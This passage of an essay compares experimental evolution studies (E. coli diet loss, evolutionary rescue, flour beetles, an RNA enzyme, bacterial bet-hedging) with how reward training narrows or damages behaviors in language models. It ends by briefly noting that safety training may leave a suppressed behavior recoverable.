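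Cooper tested these predictions in a doctoral dissertation, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000), and published the main analysis with Lenski as a journal article the same year. Cooper put bacteria from generations 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 on plates with 95 foods and a dye that responds to the cells' respiration. Of the 64 foods that gave usable readings, nine showed a loss in most populations by generation 2,000. The number rose to 16 by generation 10,000 and then stopped rising. The mutators did not have significantly narrower diets than the other populations. All 12 populations had lost the ability to use the sugar ribose by generation 2,000, and the mutation responsible gave the bacteria a small advantage on glucose. Cooper concluded that trade-offs were the main cause of the losses.

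Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the dye test and found that it showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had certainly improved. They therefore measured growth rates directly, in well-mixed cultures with one food at a time. They mostly used foods on which the dye test had found widespread losses, a choice that should have favored finding losses again.

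The table counts how often an evolved strain grew faster or slower than the ancestors on a given food.

| Generation | Strains | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations, gains outnumbered losses by 165 to 99. By generation 50,000, losses outnumbered gains by 167 to 119, but only because of the mutators, which are strains with an unusually high mutation rate. Strains with a normal mutation rate still had more gains than losses on foods that their ancestors had last eaten decades earlier. Leiby and Marx concluded that accumulated mutations caused most of the decline.

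Some of the missing abilities returned at a lower temperature. In 61 cases, a mutator could no longer grow on a food at 37°C, the temperature of the experiment, but in 35 of these it could grow at 30°C. Leiby and Marx suspect that many of the accumulated mutations make proteins unstable, which does less harm at lower temperatures. By the standard applied earlier to language models, those 35 abilities count as suppressed rather than lost.

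Trade-offs did occur, as the loss of ribose use shows. In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), Cooper accepts that trade-offs caused the early losses and accumulated mutations caused the later ones. Cooper also suggests that so many unused abilities survived because bacteria living on glucose alone have to build all their other components from it, and some of the reactions involved also help to break down other foods. Selection for growth on glucose therefore protects parts of the machinery for using those foods.

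Biologists can't easily predict which abilities will decline. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* (2016) explains why the ability to use a food should decline most when that food is processed by a different pathway from the one in use, whether the cause is a trade-off or accumulated mutations. But Leiby and Marx found that the similarity between how *E. coli* processes a food and how it processes glucose did not predict whether its ability to use that food improved or declined.

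### The same two causes in reward training

Reward training could also remove a behavior through a trade-off or through accumulated damage. In a trade-off, the weight changes that raise the reward also damage the behavior. Accumulated damage could come from noise, because training estimates each update from a limited sample, and some of the resulting changes may damage behaviors that the reward doesn't measure. Training has no copying errors, so this noise is the nearest counterpart to mutation accumulation.

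If trade-offs were the main cause, separate training runs with the same reward would tend to lose the same behaviors, mostly while the reward was rising quickly. If accumulated damage were the main cause, different runs would lose different behaviors, and the losses would continue after the reward leveled off. In that case, developers could prevent much of the damage by stopping training early, with little loss of reward. To avoid losses caused by a trade-off, they would have to accept a lower reward or change what they reward.

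In the long RLVR run that Chen and colleagues studied, losses continued after first-attempt accuracy had leveled off. This timing resembles that of accumulated damage, but Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining, not to random damage. Repeating the run with different random seeds would show whether the same solutions disappear each time, but it would not settle the cause, because chance can also decide which of several equally rewarded solutions takes over.

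The *E. coli* dispute also shows that convenient measurements can mislead. Even after Leiby and Marx excluded cases where the dye test and the growth test disagreed about whether a strain could use a food at all, the dye readings explained only 18% of the variation in growth rates. A fall in embedding distance is similarly weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. Testing the ability directly is better.

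### Population size and rescue

Experiments on evolutionary rescue begin with a change that would normally kill the population. In one set, researchers exposed hundreds of yeast populations to high concentrations of salt. Some recovered within 25 generations, but only if they had started above a threshold size. A population had to be large enough to contain resistant cells and to avoid dying out by chance before those cells multiplied.

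*Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (2013) reports a similar result for bacteria exposed to the antibiotic streptomycin. Only 3 of 47 small populations survived, compared with 25 of 48 populations in 7.5 times the volume. If the large populations had 7.5 times as many cells and each cell had the same independent chance of starting a recovery, the small populations' survival rate implies that about 39% of the large ones would survive. In the experiment, 52% survived, which is reasonably close for a prediction based on three surviving populations.

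A larger population in these experiments is like more attempts in pass@k, because it makes at least one success more likely. The experiments therefore support having many chances to find a rare solution, but they don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of population size.

### Founding variation in flour beetles

Agashe (2009), in *The Stabilizing Effect of Intraspecific Genetic Variation on Population Dynamics*, varied the genetic diversity of flour beetle populations while keeping their starting size constant. The beetles came from four strains that had lived on wheat flour in the laboratory for about 250 generations. Agashe started each population with 120 adults from one, two, three or four strains and gave it wheat flour, corn flour or both. The table shows how many populations died out over about eight generations, excluding five that were accidentally spilled or mixed.

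| Food | One strain | Two to four strains |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 6 of 18 | 1 of 25 |
| Wheat and corn | 4 of 19 | 0 of 25 |
| Corn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 25 |

No population with all four strains died out on any food. Variety affected extinction most on corn, the only food where the effect was statistically significant. However, the effect did not differ significantly between foods, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that variety matters more in new conditions.

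Variety seems to have helped for different reasons depending on the food. On wheat, populations of a single strain, Pak-3, were about as large and stable as the four-strain mixture. Agashe infers that Pak-3's genes took over the mixture, so someone who knew the beetles would stay on wheat could have used that strain alone. With both foods available, the mixture was more stable than any of the four strains alone. Agashe suggests that interbreeding may have produced beetles better suited to these conditions than any of the original strains, but did not test this directly.

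Interbreeding could help because each strain was better at a different trait. On corn, Pak-3 females laid 5.4 eggs a day, and 54% of the eggs survived to adulthood. Col-2 females laid only 1.5 eggs a day, but 86% survived. That is about 2.9 surviving offspring a day for Pak-3 and 1.3 for Col-2. A beetle with Pak-3's egg-laying rate and Col-2's egg survival would have about 4.6. Drawing more samples from a fixed policy doesn't combine its behaviors this way, although a language model can sometimes combine two methods in a single answer.

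Mixing strains may also have helped by relieving the effects of inbreeding, since each strain had bred separately for a long time. That benefit has no counterpart in training. *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* (2023) notes that theory predicts less rescue in populations with more inbreeding depression and more harmful mutations.

A follow-up by Agashe, Falk and Bolnick (2011), *Effects of founding genetic variation on adaptation to a novel resource*, studied the populations that survived on corn. Those founded with more genetic variation recovered faster after the initial decline. Within two years, the surviving populations laid more eggs, more of their eggs survived, and their larvae developed faster. Founding variation sped up only the increase in egg-laying, even though the strains had also differed in egg survival and development time. Variation in a trait therefore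 did not guarantee that the trait would improve faster.

### Hidden variation in an RNA enzyme

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested whether variation with no visible effect can help when conditions change. They used two separate populations of an RNA enzyme that cuts other RNA. For ten generations, they introduced about one mutation per molecule per generation and kept only the molecules that could still cut RNA. At the end, both populations cut RNA about as well as at the start, although more than 99% of the sampled molecules had mutations.

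They then gave both mutated populations and the original, unmutated one a chemically altered target that was harder to cut. The difference was greatest after five generations, when the two mutated populations had improved about eight and six times as fast as the original.

A variant with four particular mutations explained much of the improvement in one of the populations. It cut the new target at more than twice the original enzyme's rate. None of the four mutations had given a significant advantage on the old target, and one had made the enzyme worse. The researchers did not find the full combination in either population before the target changed, but hidden variation had already brought one population close to it, with many molecules carrying two or three of the four mutations.

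This is good evidence that variation can be useful even when it does nothing in the original conditions. But the population needed several generations of mutation and selection after conditions changed. A robot whose weights are fixed can use only the behaviors it already has. If its developers can retrain it, a behavior that almost works may be a useful starting point.

### Bet-hedging under an extreme rule

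In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) created conditions in which a common type always failed. They grew 12 lines of bacteria in alternating still and shaken cultures. Each round continued until a new type appeared, which they recognized by how its colonies looked. They used a single colony of the new type to start the next round and discarded everything else.

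In most lines, each new type required a new mutation. But two of the 12 lines evolved a strain that switched at random between making and not making a capsule around its cells, and so formed two kinds of colony. Such a strain could always supply a new-looking colony without another mutation. Both switching strains lasted for the remaining seven rounds. No switching strain evolved in the 12 control lines, where the researchers always kept the ancestral colony type.

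The researchers then repeated the procedure with one switching strain but no longer counted its two forms as new. New types drove the strain to extinction every time, and some of these didn't switch. The researchers report that faster-growing types would also have eliminated the strain if each round had not started from a single colony.

Random switching therefore persisted only while the selection rule rewarded it. In the corridor robot example, the rule resembles an opponent who blocks whichever route the robot has been using, rather than a cart parked in its way by chance.

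The evolution of switching also depended on earlier changes, so a selection rule that favors hedging does not guarantee that hedging will appear. The final mutation caused switching even in the original ancestor, but there it lowered growth instead of raising it. When the researchers reran a round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the strain's immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original ancestor.

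### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Evolutionary rescue is harder to demonstrate in the wild. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (2025) explains that researchers need many populations to estimate the chance of extinction, and many generations to show that selection changed the outcome. A population may also recover because conditions improved. *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* (2023) adds that laboratory tests often leave out features of wild populations, including how their numbers are regulated.

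*Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes* (2025) acknowledges that rapid genetic change can soften the effects of extreme weather when a population has substantial variation, but says that robust predictions remain difficult. The experiments therefore provide better evidence about whether variation can help than about how often it will.

### Separate individuals and shared weights

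The comparison so far has treated each of a policy's outputs as a type in a population. But the same weights produce all of these outputs, so the network also resembles a single genome with many abilities.

When one strain of beetle outcompetes another, the losing strain becomes rarer, but its remaining members keep their genes. Reward training, by contrast, changes weights that a network's behaviors share, so it can damage a neglected behavior directly, as it did in the model that played Alice and Bob.

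Sharing can also protect or improve an unused skill. The *E. coli* strains grew faster on many foods they never received, and some of the reward-trained robots got better at handling situations absent from their training. *E. coli* is therefore a closer comparison than the beetles for what happens to an unused skill. A mixed beetle population is more like a set of separately trained policies, such as the ten in the DOMiNO experiments.

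Selection alone narrows a population, as it narrows a policy's outputs, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the range of abilities in each genome or network. For example, the strains with a normal mutation rate gained more than they lost on other foods during 50,000 generations of selection on glucose.

### Disuse without mutation

Unused genes decay because cells make copying errors, but a model's weights don't change while people sample from it, so an ability remains even if nobody uses it for a year. Only further training or some other change to the weights can damage it. Disuse is a risk during training because updates can change behaviors that aren't being rewarded.

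Mutation also supplies new variants, whereas sampling from fixed weights doesn't change what a model can produce. More samples can reveal a rare behavior or an output that nobody has seen before, but the weights already gave it some probability.

### Switching, retraining and saved copies

The yeast, beetle and RNA populations needed generations to adapt because the useful variants had to multiply. A model can change its behavior within one task without changes to its weights, as the language models did in unfamiliar games. Individual organisms can also adjust to their surroundings, but these experiments mostly measured changes in populations.

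Developers can also retrain a model or return to an earlier version. A wild population cannot recover its ancestors, but Lenski's group can revive earlier bacteria because it froze samples every 500 generations. A saved base model serves the same purpose as these samples.

A saved copy of the base model helps only if someone notices the problem and has time to act. It is little help to a robot stuck without a connection, or to a customer who can't access the developer's earlier models. Restoring the base model also gives up the benefits of fine-tuning, so developers may prefer to use it to generate examples for retraining. Even so, a behavior missing from the deployed model is a much smaller loss than the extinction of the last beetles able to live on corn, because the saved copy may still have the behavior.

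### Choosing the conditions of selection

Natural selection acts only on current conditions, but developers can plan for future ones by varying the training conditions, changing the rewards or using a larger β. Beaumont and colleagues had similar control when they chose a rule that favored switching.

This control makes incidental variety less important when developers know what will change, because they can train for it directly. Variety is most valuable when the change is unforeseen and the model must respond before anyone can retrain it. The theory supports this conclusion more than the beetle data do, since the data did not show a clear difference between familiar and new food.

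### When more variety is worse

The *E. coli* mutators had the most new mutations but lost the most abilities. The switching bacteria could produce two forms, but faster-growing rivals replaced them once the rule stopped favoring switching. In both cases, the value of variation depended on the kind of variation and its disadvantages.

Whether variation is desirable also depends on who benefits. Resistance to antibiotics is a form of evolutionary rescue in which rare resistant bacteria survive the treatment and multiply, so variation among the bacteria is bad for the patient. *Evolutionary rescue* cites evidence that patients who took an antibiotic within the past month are very likely to carry bacteria resistant to it, and that the effect can last up to a year.

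Developers are in the doctor's position when they train a model to stop giving instructions for making weapons. If the behavior becomes rare but remains possible, a user may find a prompt that brings it back, or later training may make it common again.
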